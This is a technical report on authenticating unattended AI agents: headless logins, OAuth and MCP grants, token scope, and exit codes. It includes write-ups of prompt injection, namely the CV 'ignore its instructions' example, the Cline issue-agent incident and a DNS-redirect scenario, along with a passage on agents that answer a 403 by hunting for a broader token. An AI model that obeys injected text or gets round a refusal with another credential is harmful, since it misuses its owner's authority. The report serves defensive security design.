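# Credentials for unattended AI agents: headless authentication, secret injection, scope and audit trails

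## What does an unattended agent need before it can use a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function that lets the program read or change something outside itself, such as a command that edits a file or a request to a payment service. An agent runs unattended when nobody is present to log in, approve an action or correct a mistake.

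Most useful tools require a login, so the agent needs credentials. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key or token. People have given credentials to automated overnight jobs for decades, and much of the subject is ordinary security engineering. The new part is that a language model chooses which calls to make.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

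A service has to establish who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). Saltzer and Schroeder drew this distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, and it still holds. They pictured a guard at a door who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. They called the holder of the permissions the "principal" because that party is also accountable for how the permissions are used. An agent's principal could be the person who set it up, the agent itself, or a temporary identity created for a single run. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security, treat the choice as an open question that different fields answer differently.

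The simplest credential is a password, a secret string that a person types. An API key does the same job for a program. The service issues a long random string, and the program sends it with each request to the service's API (the set of requests it accepts from other software).

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how programs use these tokens under OAuth, the standard that lets an account's owner allow a program to act on the account without giving it the password. The program adds one line to its request, `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token. The service requires no other proof, so a stolen copy of the token works as well as the original.

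The standard therefore emphasizes limits on tokens. Scope is the set of actions and resources that a token permits. When the code-hosting company GitHub introduced narrower tokens, it gave the example of one that can only read issues, not code (GitHub, 2022). Its older tokens gave access to every repository their owner could access, and could last indefinitely. Audience is the service for which a token is valid; a service that checks it will reject tokens meant for other services. Expiry is the time after which the token stops working, and Jones and Hardt recommend an hour or less.

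Services also have standard ways to refuse a request. If the token has expired, the service returns a 401 error, and the program may fetch a new token and try again. If the token is valid but has too little permission, the service returns a 403, which may name the scope the request needs. A person who read that reply would ask somebody for more access, but an agent's response is less predictable.

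### A nightly job

Suppose a small software project keeps its code on GitHub and manages its domain through Cloudflare. At 2 a.m. every night, an agent starts on a rented server and reads the new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone may file on a public project. It writes a fix for one of them and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before merging. Then it updates one DNS record, which browsers use to find the server for `preview.example.com`, so that the maintainer can try the new version in the morning.

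The job needs a key for the company that serves the language model, a token for the repository and a token for the DNS record. The last two are already broader than the job. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* includes a template for updating code and opening a pull request. It grants write access to the repository's contents, pull requests and workflow files, which are the scripts that GitHub's build machines run. According to the template's description, users should remove workflow access if the job doesn't need it. The description also mentions pushing code to main, the project's primary branch, so a token that can propose a change can also make it directly unless the project has protected that branch.

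Cloudflare's *Create API token* shows how to limit a DNS token to one zone, meaning all the records of one domain. The "Edit" permission lets the token create, read, update, delete and list records, so an agent that needs to change one record can delete every record in the zone.

A person doing this work by hand would step in at several points. At two in the morning most of them are empty.

| Moment | What a person normally does | What happens in the nightly job |
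|---|---|---|
| Creating a token | Logs in through a browser, picks permissions and an expiry date, copies the secret | Somebody does this in advance |
| Approval by the organization | An administrator reviews the token; until then it reads only public material | Somebody does this in advance, or the first run fails |
| Logging in | Types a password, confirms a prompt on a phone | Nobody is there |
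| Expiry | Notices the error and makes a new token | The job fails until somebody notices |
| Running a command or writing a file | Reads the agent's request and approves it | Settings fixed beforehand decide |
| Pull request | Reviews the change | A maintainer still does this, in the morning |
| DNS change | Looks at the record before saving it | Nobody looks, and the change goes live |

The last two rows differ in whether a person can catch a mistake before it takes effect, which matters throughout this report. Someone can review a bad pull request before merging it, but a bad DNS update made overnight takes effect before anyone is awake.

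An unattended agent loses the safeguard of user approval, which is imperfect even when a user is present. Coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex ask their users before they write files or run commands, but Kim and colleagues warn that frequent prompts wear people down until they approve risky actions blindly.

### How an agent differs from a scheduled script

A programmer could write most of this job as an ordinary script that uses the same tokens and runs on a timer. The script's author decides every call in advance, so anyone can read the code and list the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its calls at run time, based on the task and what it has read so far. Nobody can list those calls beforehand, and they may change from day to day.

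Scripts and agents also handle failure differently. A script that gets a 403 usually stops, unless its author wrote a fallback. An agent passes the error message to its model as ordinary text, and the model picks the next action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) gives a small example from LlamaIndex, a popular framework for building agents. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the framework reports "not found" to the model and raises no security alarm. Continuing after an error is often useful, as when an agent corrects a misspelled file name. But an agent can also respond to a refusal by searching the disk for a token with more permissions. Whether it does so depends on the model's training and on what the agent can access.

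Both programs also read issues that strangers wrote. The script treats an issue as data that it can copy, count or search, while the agent reads it in the same stream of text as its instructions.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in untrusted material instead of those its user intended. In an indirect attack, the adversary never interacts with the model directly (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026) but leaves text where the agent will find it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview.

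That title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. No such fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can label untrusted text and train models to give it less weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent them completely.

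Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a test of 27 models on injections worded to look like a necessary step of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorized call in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models, of the sort people choose for high-volume work, in 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the call, while GPT-4o mini always did. These were attempts in a sandbox, not breaches, and the results come from one independent researcher who also built a defence against such injections. Even a low rate can be risky for an unattended job, because an attacker can keep trying. GLM-5.2 attempted the call in 8.7% of trials. If that rate held each night independently, an attacker who filed one issue containing such an injection every night would have about a 60% chance of triggering at least one attempted call within ten nights.

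An agent similar to the nightly job has already been attacked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection against an agent that sorted incoming GitHub issues for Cline, a coding tool. The attack, combined with a weakness in the project's build system, exposed the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February 2026 somebody used a still-valid token to publish an unauthorized version, which also installed OpenClaw, a program users had not intended to install. Cline revoked the token the same day.

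### The confused deputy

The deeper problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

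No single check failed, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own and its user's, and could not specify which to use for a given file. It was a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it for somebody who lacks that authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an office example, in which an employee without access to the HR database asks an agent with access for everybody's salaries.

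In the nightly job, the stranger might write an issue saying that the preview site is broken and that the fix is to point `preview.example.com` at a certain address, which is the attacker's machine. If the agent complies, Cloudflare receives a request that passes every check, because the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for Cloudflare, and has permission to edit that zone. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

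Agent frameworks do little about this by default. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent has, but unless the developer adds a check, none of them compares the values the model fills in against a policy before the call runs. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The framework's own validation could establish only that the account number was well formed.

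Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should assume the confusion and limit the harm it can do. The principle for doing so is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a script, because the model partly determines what the job requires. In practice the owner has to set permissions for the whole job and accept that they will be wider than any one night's calls need.

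Under a stricter version of the rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model reading somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. The nightly job partly complies. An attacker who injects instructions into an issue gains little on a public repository, where any stranger can open a pull request, provided that the agent's token cannot push to main. But strangers cannot edit the project's DNS, so the rule means that the process that reads the issues should not hold the DNS token at all.

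### Four requirements

No finished standard yet tells the project's owner how to arrange all this. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence was still taking comments in 2026 on NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" here means AI). But the nightly job does show what any arrangement has to provide:

- The agent must be able to log in without a person, or the job stops at a password or browser prompt and does nothing until morning.
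- The secret must reach the program safely, or copies of it end up in prompts, logs and generated code, where anyone who finds one can use it.
- The scope must be narrow, or a single mistaken or injected call can damage everything the account controls, a danger that the PocketOS deletion illustrates in a later section.
- The run must leave a usable record, or nobody can establish afterwards which identity changed the DNS entry, with which token, or what else it did that night.

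An agent that meets one of these requirements still has to meet the others. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that an agent that never sees a secret can still carry out a destructive operation that the secret permits. This point goes against their own interest, since their company sells a vault that keeps keys away from agents.

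## What should a command-line tool do when nobody can log in?

A command-line tool, such as GitHub's `gh` for working with repositories, is a program that people run by typing text commands. Agents rely on these tools because a model can write a command as easily as any other text, but many of the tools are designed for a person to log in at the keyboard.

CLI Agent Spec's *Headless Authentication / OAuth Browser Flow Blocking*, part of a guide to building tools for agents, describes a typical failure. ("Headless" means without a screen or browser.) An agent runs `gh auth login`. The tool offers to open github.com in a browser, the agent sends Enter, and the tool waits for somebody to finish logging in. The server has no browser and nobody is using it, so the command never returns. Other tools wait for somebody to type a token, or to enter a code on a second device. A job can also run for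 months on a stored login, then hang when the login expires. The log may show no error, because the tool is still waiting.

CLI Agent Spec's *Interactivity & TTY Requirements* lists everyday commands that hang the same way logins do, such as `git commit`, which opens a text editor. The hardest to spot are commands that prompt for input only when a configuration file is missing, because they run without prompting on the developer's own machine and hang on a new one.

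### A fingerprint nobody can give

The password manager 1Password has a command, `op`, that passes stored secrets to other programs. Prescod (2026) told the company in *Can we get a gh auth login style flow for the CLI?* that `op` hung when coding agents such as Claude Code ran it in a remote environment, because it was waiting for a password or fingerprint that nobody could supply.

The usual remedy is a service account, which belongs to a program and has its own token. Prescod didn't want one, and called giving an autonomous agent a long-lived token "a massive security step backward". Prescod wanted `op` to print a link that the user could open in a browser on another machine to approve the login and give the agent a temporary session. A 1Password employee promised on 13 April to ask internally. Prescod asked again on 9 June, and the thread shows no answer.

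The objection is sound, because a thief can keep using a long-lived token. The proposed fix would suit a developer whose agent works in another window, but nobody would open the nightly job's link until morning. Somebody has to arrange that job's credential beforehand, though the credential itself can be short-lived. In July 2026, 1Password opened a public preview of a tool that issues credentials for a single run of GitHub's automation service (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

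Remote approval also protects less than it seems to. In *Remote approval for op CLI / desktop prompts to support Agentic Workflows*, a related thread started by Gregory (2026), users asked to approve such requests from their phones, and they were still adding votes at the end of September. One of them, who runs agents as background services, complained that the existing prompt shows a long path to a copy of Python but doesn't name the secret, and that accepting it opens the whole vault. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* reports the same trouble with several agents running at once, when a fingerprint prompt could have come from any of them.

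### Detect, look, then fail

A command-line tool should first check whether a person is there to respond. The usual test, called `isatty`, checks whether the tool's input comes from a terminal, the text window in which a person types. If it doesn't, as is normally the case in a scheduled job, the tool should never open a browser or prompt for input.

The check can be wrong in both directions. Some agent runtimes give each command a simulated terminal, so the tool detects a terminal when no person is there. Other detection methods miss people who are present. According to Gemini CLI's *Troubleshooting guide*, Google's coding agent runs as if unattended when the name of any environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts) begins with `CI_`. A developer who has a `CI_TOKEN` variable therefore gets no prompt. An explicit switch avoids the guesswork. In the tool from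 Octolens, a keyword-monitoring service, the `--json` option turns off all prompts, even on a real terminal.

Next, the tool should look for a credential before it gives up. Gemini CLI's developers got this order wrong in March 2026. In *fix(core, a2a-server): prevent hang during OAuth in non-interactive sessions*, spencer426 (2026) fixed a hang by making the program stop with a fatal error when nobody was present. But in a companion server, the new code checked whether the session was headless before it looked for a credential, so it also blocked jobs that had supplied a valid one. The same developer reversed the order later that month in *fix(a2a-server): prioritize ADC before evaluating headless constraints for auth initialization* (2026).

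A machine may hold several credentials, so the tool's manual has to state which one wins. Unblocked's *Authenticate the CLI*, the manual for a tool that gives coding agents background on a company's software, sets out this sequence:

1. the token in the variable `UNBLOCKED_API_TOKEN`
2. the file that `UNBLOCKED_API_TOKEN_FILE` points to
3. the tool's own credential file

Unblocked recommends the file in step 2 over the variable in step 1, because other programs can sometimes read variables (a later section compares the two). But the tool checks the variable first, so an old token left there overrides a new one in the file.

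Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, has the opposite priority. Under the current rules in Kiro's *Headless mode*, a stored login takes precedence over the key in `KIRO_API_KEY`. Beach's *Run Kiro CLI programmatically*, the tech lead's introduction to headless mode, presented that variable as the only difference from an ordinary session. If a developer once logged in on the server and never logged out, the nightly job runs as that developer, even though its owner supplied a separate key. Kiro reports which credential it chose at startup, which helps if somebody reads the log.

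The data-catalogue company Atlan offers a better way to find out. Its tool's `auth status` command shows whether a usable credential exists, where it came from and whose identity it carries, without printing the secret. If there is no usable credential, the command finishes with exit code 4 instead of 0, the code for success. The nightly job could run such a check before spending money on the model. Better still, its owner could schedule one for five in the afternoon, when somebody can still replace a bad token. The check covers only the login, so a token that passes may still lack permission to change the DNS record.

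If the search finds nothing, the tool should exit at once and name what is missing in a form another program can read. Suppose the nightly job changes its DNS record with an imaginary tool called `dnstool`. In the transcript below, `< /dev/null` gives the command empty input in place of a keyboard, and `echo $?` prints the exit code.

```
$ dnstool update preview.example.com --address 203.0.113.10 --json < /dev/null
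{
  "ok": false,
  "data": null,
  "error": {
    "code": "TOKEN_MISSING",
    "message": "No credential found. Set DNSTOOL_TOKEN_FILE.",
    "auth_methods": [{"type": "env_var", "name": "DNSTOOL_TOKEN_FILE"}]
  }
}
$ echo $?
8

$ export DNSTOOL_TOKEN_FILE=/run/secrets/dns-token
$ dnstool update preview.example.com --address 203.0.113.10 --json < /dev/null
{
  "ok": true,
  "data": {"name": "preview.example.com", "address": "203.0.113.10"},
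  "error": null
}
$ echo $?
0
```

The layout follows CLI Agent Spec's *--headless and --token-env-var Flags for Auth Commands*, and exit code 8 comes from the table in its *Schema*. To test a tool, the guide suggests running a command with no credentials and an empty input, and checking that it exits within two seconds with an error like the one above. For tools that hang anyway, it suggests trying a read-only status command first and, if that hasn't finished after about five seconds, killing it and assuming that the login is missing. The command should be read-only because one killed halfway through a write may already have changed something.

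CLI Agent Spec is a useful checklist, but not yet a standard. API Evangelist's independent appraisal, *CLI Agent Spec*, found one maintainer, no adopters, and documentation that contradicts itself on exit codes. For a missing login, one page gives code 4 and another gives 8. The project ran a small test of its ideas, not limited to logins, in which a model tried five scenarios three times each. API Evangelist reports that the model got the right answer in 14 of 15 attempts with tools that followed the guide and 8 of 15 with tools that didn't.

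Each company picks its own exit codes. GitHub's *gh exit-codes* assigns 4 to a command that needs a login. In Kiro's *Exit codes*, 4 means the tool could not find the agent the user named, and login errors share code 1 with most other failures. Gemini CLI uses 41 for login errors. An agent that works with several tools therefore can't rely on the exit code alone, and the named error in the output matters more.

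### Missing, expired or forbidden

A service can turn the nightly job away for quite different reasons, and each needs a different response.

| Situation | Reply from the service | Exit code and error in CLI Agent Spec | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | None if the tool checks first, otherwise 401 | 8, `TOKEN_MISSING` | Somebody supplies one, then the job runs again |
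| Expired credential | 401 | 8, `TOKEN_EXPIRED` | The tool renews it, if it can do so without a person, and tries again |
| Valid credential, not permitted | 403 | 7, `PERMISSION_DENIED` | The job stops and reports the refusal |

If the tool reports all of these as "authentication failed", the agent has to guess the cause. It may mistake an expired token for a permanent refusal and abandon a job it could have finished by renewing the token. It may also mistake a refusal for a login problem and keep renewing a valid token. These retries use model time and cannot succeed, so CLI Agent Spec recommends limiting them to, for example, three attempts.

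The more dangerous guess is that another credential will work. Under the HTTP standard, a program that receives a 403 should not automatically repeat the request with the same credentials, but it may try again with different ones. This is harmless in a browser, where a person chooses between a work account and a personal one, but an agent may pick up any token on the disk. The deletion at PocketOS, which a later section covers, began with a credential mismatch.

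The standard also lets a server answer 404, "not found", to hide something the caller isn't allowed to see. If the agent's token has no access to a private repository, the agent may conclude that the repository does not exist and create a new one. CLI Agent Spec's advice for "not found" is to stop or to create the missing item.

Tools vary in how well they separate login problems from missing permissions. Octolens' *Exit codes* lists 3 for login problems and 5 for missing permissions. The testing service TestSprite exits with 3 for both, so an agent has to read the named error to tell them apart. AWS says its command-line tool returns 253 when credentials are missing and 254 when the service returns any error, so an expired token and a forbidden action can produce the same code.

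CLI Agent Spec's *gh — Fix Report* (2026) found that when a token is invalid or expired, GitHub's `gh` tool suggests running `gh auth login`. An agent that follows this advice reaches the browser prompt described at the start of this section. The report also found that `gh` exits with 0, the code for success, after such a failure. GitHub's manual contradicts this, so a project that relies on the exit code should test the version of `gh` it uses.

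### Approving tool calls in advance

A person at the keyboard logs in and approves the agent's actions. An API key replaces only the login, so someone has to decide before the run starts which actions to approve, as in Kiro's headless mode.

The user starts Kiro with `--no-interactive` and a written instruction. Kiro has nobody to ask, so it denies any tool call that would need approval. The user can approve everything with `--trust-all-tools`, or list particular tools. This command, close to one in Kiro's manual, lets an agent read and search files but not change them:

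```
kiro-cli chat --v3 --no-interactive --trust-tools=read_file,grep_search \
  "Review this change for security issues"
```

Kiro recommends approving tools by name where possible, but its error message for a denied call suggests approving all of them: "Use --trust-all-tools to auto-approve." A developer who finds this message the morning after a failed run has an easy fix, but it is the broadest one available.

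Approving tools by name works well for a reviewer that only reads. The nightly job has to edit files and run commands, and approving the tools for that allows more than their names suggest. In Kiro, approving `write` also approves deleting files, and an approved tool can act outside the project's folder. Approving the shell, the tool that runs commands, allows even more, because an agent with a shell can run `gh`, contact Cloudflare or read any file its account can open. For that job, approving tools by name is nearly the same as trusting everything, so something other than the tool list has to limit what the agent can do.

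One option is a hook, a small program that Kiro runs before each tool call and that can block the call, even under `--trust-all-tools`. The project's owner could write one that rejects any DNS command for a name other than `preview.example.com`. But if the hook asks for confirmation, `--trust-all-tools` approves the request automatically, so a hook for unattended use should either allow or block the call without asking.

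Another option is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. Docker's sandboxes run Kiro with all tools trusted by default. This can protect the server, but a sandbox that contains the Cloudflare token and can reach Cloudflare doesn't protect the other DNS records. Kiro also has its own sandbox, but if that fails to start, Kiro prints a warning and continues without it. Nobody is there to read the warning during an unattended job, so the job should use the `--sandbox` option, which makes Kiro stop instead.

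The approvals also need protection. In Beach's example, a file in the repository lists the tools the agent may use without asking. Anyone who could push directly to the main branch could rewrite that file, so he turned on branch protection. Without it, the nightly agent could edit the file and approve more tools for its next run if it followed a stranger's instructions.

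## How can an agent get an access token without a person present?

Every way of supplying a command-line tool with a credential needs a person at some point, even if only to register an account or write a rule. The methods differ in how often that person has to step in again and in what stays on the server between runs, where an attacker could copy it.

### An API key, or one login in advance

A static API key takes the least work. The nightly job's owner creates it once and copies it to the server, and nearly every service supports this. But the key alone proves who the agent is, and it is sent with every call. It can leak from the server, from any log that records full requests, or from the service that receives it.

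In OAuth, an authorization server checks a long-lived credential and issues a short-lived access token. The agent sends only the access token to the service it calls. Each way of getting an access token is called a "grant".

Denniss (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Grant*, describes a grant for machines without a browser, which needs a person once:

1. The tool sends its client ID, a public name for the program, to the authorization server.
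2. The server returns a long device code, which the tool keeps, and a short user code with a web address, which the tool displays.
3. A person opens the address on a phone or laptop, logs in, enters the user code and approves the request.
4. Meanwhile the tool sends the device code to the server every few seconds. After the approval, the server replies with an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

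A refresh token is a credential for getting new access tokens. The nightly job can send it to the authorization server, receive an access token and start work. The refresh token has to stay on the job's server between runs, so it needs as much protection as an API key, although the job sends it only to the authorization server, not to GitHub's or Cloudflare's ordinary API.

The job shouldn't start this login by itself. Authlib, a Python library for building authorization servers, makes the codes expire after 30 minutes by default and tells tools to wait at least five seconds between attempts. A job that started the login at 2 a.m. would try up to 360 times and stop at 2:30. Denniss recommends starting only when a user asks for it, not automatically when an earlier session expires. The owner should therefore log in during the day and check that the server issued a refresh token, since issuing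 one is optional.

### An account for the agent

With the client credentials grant, nobody has to approve anything once the owner has registered the agent. ("Client" is OAuth's word for the program that asks for a token.) In the simpler form, registration produces a client ID and a client secret. Suppose the project moved its DNS to a provider that supports this grant. Whenever the job needed a token, it would send a request like this one, with line breaks added for reading:

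```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=client_credentials
&client_id=nightly-agent
&client_secret=...
&resource=https://dns.example.com/mcp
```

The last line names the service the token is for. The server returns an access token. When the token expires, the job sends the same request again and so doesn't need a refresh token.

An agent can request an access token without a person present by following *OAuth Client Credentials*, part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. MCP's documentation warns that anyone who copies the client secret can silently log in as the agent until someone replaces the secret, and recommends using a signature instead.

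For that, the owner generates a pair of keys. The private key stays with the agent and makes signatures. The public key, which the owner registers with the authorization server, can only check them. Each night the job signs a short statement and sends it in place of the secret. The statement is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text made up of fields called claims:

```
{
  "iss": "nightly-agent",
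  "sub": "nightly-agent",
  "aud": "https://auth.example.com",
  "iat": 1796436000,
  "exp": 1796436300
}
```

`iss` (issuer) identifies who signed the statement, and `sub` (subject) identifies who it is about. Both are the agent's client ID here because the agent signs a statement about itself. `aud` (audience) is the authorization server that should accept the statement. `iat` and `exp` give the times when the statement was signed and when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here those times are 2:00 and 2:05 a.m. UTC on 5 December 2026. MCP's sample code uses the same five-minute lifetime.

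This is safer than using a shared secret because the private key is never sent. Anyone who intercepts the JWT has at most five minutes to use it. If each JWT carries a unique ID in the `jti` claim, the authorization server can also refuse to accept the same one twice.

A client could previously set the audience claim to the address of the server's token endpoint, where the server issues tokens. According to Model Context Protocol, RFC 10070 (RFCs are the documents in which internet standards appear) now permits only the server's issuer identifier, the address that identifies the server.

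*Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on clients that use more than one authorization server, found by Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele, security researchers at the University of Stuttgart. A client learns a server's addresses from a document that the server publishes. It can check the issuer identifier in that document against the place it fetched the document from, but it can't check the other addresses this way. A malicious server can therefore list an honest server's token endpoint as its own. If the client copies that address into the JWT's audience field, `aud`, and then sends the JWT to a different address that the attacker controls, the attacker obtains a JWT addressed to the honest server and can use it to impersonate the client there (Würtele, 2025, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security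 BCP*).

The fix can break an unattended job. Jones and colleagues note that an updated client works with both old and new servers, but some older clients will fail against a server that enforces the new rule. A nightly job that uses an old OAuth library could stop working when its provider upgrades, even if its owner changes nothing.

### The first secret

A signing key is still a file that somebody can copy. Moving it into a password vault doesn't solve this, because the agent then needs another credential to open the vault. Engineers call this the first-secret problem. The documentation for MCP's Go library, on pkg.go.dev, is likewise written for owners who have already registered a client ID and secret.

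Workload identity avoids the problem by relying on the hosting platform to identify the program. The platform started the program, so it can sign a statement about which program is running. The statement is a JWT much like the one above, except that `iss` names the platform. An authorization server that trusts the platform accepts the statement and returns a short-lived token.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, works like this:

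1. The owner writes a rule at the receiving service, for example that jobs on the main branch of a certain repository may have a certain role.
2. The file that defines the job gives it permission to request identity statements.
3. During the run, the job asks GitHub for a statement addressed to that service. GitHub signs one that names the repository and the branch.
4. The job sends the statement to the service, which fetches GitHub's public keys, checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and compares the subject with the owner's rule.
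5. The service returns a temporary token.

The owner stores no secret, but the rule in step 1 must check more than the issuer. GitHub signs statements for every repository it hosts, so a rule that checks only the issuer would admit anyone with a GitHub account.

The nightly job runs on a rented server, where GitHub can't confirm its identity. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, covers such machines. A program that needs an identity connects locally to a helper process on the server, without presenting any secret. The helper checks with the operating system which process is calling and under which user account, looks for a matching entry that an administrator wrote earlier, and returns a signed certificate or JWT with a name such as `spiffe://example.org/nightly-agent`. The helper must also prove its own identity, which it can do with a document that the cloud provider signs for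 each rented machine.

This is a lot of infrastructure for a two-person project. Also, if the entry identifies the agent by user account, the helper can't distinguish the agent from a script that the agent has downloaded and run under the same account.

Workload identity helps only if the receiving service accepts the platform's statement of the agent's identity. If the service accepts only API keys, the owner still has to store a key, although a vault can accept the platform's statement and release the key for the length of the run. The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) signed-JWT method can use workload identity directly, and the documentation for MCP's Python library describes the JWT as typically coming from a workload identity platform.

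### What MCP prescribes

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. It can run locally, on the same machine as the agent, or remotely, where the agent reaches it over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the 28 July 2026 revision, makes authorization optional and treats local and remote servers differently.

A local MCP server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment, usually from an environment variable, rather than use MCP's OAuth procedure. The official text from March 2025 already had this rule in the same words (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The owner can choose the method, since MCP allows the variable to hold either a 90-day API key or a 15-minute token from a workload identity exchange.

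Remote servers that require a login should follow OAuth. The agent's client calls the server without a token and receives a 401 error that points it to the right authorization server. It then opens a browser, where a person logs in and approves, and the client swaps the resulting code for an access token. The request must name the MCP server for which the client wants the token. That server must reject tokens issued for any other service, and must not pass tokens along. (A later section covers how a server can ask for a token with more scope.)

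An unattended agent can start the authorization process but gets stuck when the browser opens for a person to log in. If it has a refresh token from an earlier login, it can use that to get a new access token. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that company systems have run background work this way for years, but the specification warns clients not to assume that they will receive a refresh token.

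The March 2025 MCP specification listed two grants: browser login for an agent acting for a human, and client credentials for a program acting for itself, such as an agent that checks a shop's inventory. Later revisions dropped client credentials. In proposal SEP-1046, *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, McAdams (2025) complained that the specification no longer covered what to do when no user is available. He wanted the grant back in the main text, with signed JWTs recommended and client secrets permitted.

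The client credentials grant came back as an optional extension instead. Model Context Protocol now has two authorization extensions, one for client credentials and one for companies that manage access centrally. Both are off by default, and an extension works only if the agent's client and the server both support it.

Few MCP clients support the client credentials extension. Zuplo, a company that sells API management, reports that MCP's compatibility table shows no client with support for it, and that the documentation for both ChatGPT and Claude rules out this kind of login. (Zuplo also calls the extension a draft, but the official page links to a stable version dated 28 July 2026.) MCP's TypeScript and Python libraries do support it, so people who write their own agents can use it. An owner with a ready-made agent can have a small script fetch the token before the run and put it in the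 request header, if the agent allows custom headers. The script should also renew the token, or a long run will fail partway through.

McAdams expected most people who needed something quickly to use client secrets, because the rules for signed JWTs were unfinished. MCP has since defined some of the missing rules through the claims described above.

A client that logs in automatically must also avoid sending its secret to an attacker. The MCP server specifies which authorization server the client should use, so a malicious MCP server could specify one that the attacker runs. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* therefore requires clients to tie stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them and never use them with another. The sample code for client credentials does this by fixing the expected issuer in advance.

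### In whose name does the agent act?

A token from the device grant identifies the person who approved it, while a token from client credentials identifies the agent itself. The choice of grant affects what the agent can do and who its actions are attributed to.

A separate account is better for the nightly job. If the job uses the maintainer's token, GitHub shows the maintainer as the author of each pull request. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so on a project that requires an approval, someone else would have to review the agent's work. If the agent has its own account, the maintainer can approve its requests. The job also keeps working if the maintainer leaves the project. Someone still has to be responsible for the account, and the token doesn't identify that person.

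An agent that answers requests from many people may have more access than the person asking. The HR agent in the confused deputy example had its own access to everybody's salaries, and the database had no way to identify which employee was asking. If the agent instead presents a token in that employee's name, the database can apply the employee's permissions and reject requests for salaries the employee isn't allowed to see.

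Token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines, produces such tokens. The agent sends the authorization server the person's token and, optionally, one of its own. The server checks both and issues a new token for the next service:

```
{
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "hr-agent" },
  "aud": "https://hr.example.com",
  "scope": "salary.read"
}
```

The `act` claim names the actor, so the HR system can see that the agent is calling on Maria's behalf. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Maria, so nobody can tell from the token that an agent was involved.

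*Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, a HashiCorp guide by Lynch and Panchal, gives an example of a similar exchange with Microsoft's identity service. A user logs in to a web application, and the agent exchanges the user's token for one that names both the user and the agent. A tool then presents the new token to Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing secrets and creating temporary ones. Vault reads the user's groups and creates a short-lived database password with matching permissions.

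The guide's example shows that a token exchange doesn't necessarily narrow an agent's permissions. The agent requests only permission to read products, but the token it receives also lets it list, write and delete them. The owner of such a system should check the scopes in the returned token as well as those in the request. The agent also proves its identity to Microsoft with a client secret, so the first-secret problem remains.

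#### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

MCP's other extension applies token exchange across a whole company. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed it in June 2025, and *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced a stable version on 18 June 2026. The extension is for employees who would otherwise have to approve every MCP server separately.

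Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how an agent's client can use an employee's login to get an access token. The employee logs in to the client through the company's identity provider, the service that handles its single sign-on, and the client keeps the signed record of that login. When the agent needs an MCP server, the client sends the record to the identity provider, which checks company policy. If the policy allows access, the provider returns a signed grant addressed to that MCP server's authorization server. The client exchanges the grant there for an access token.

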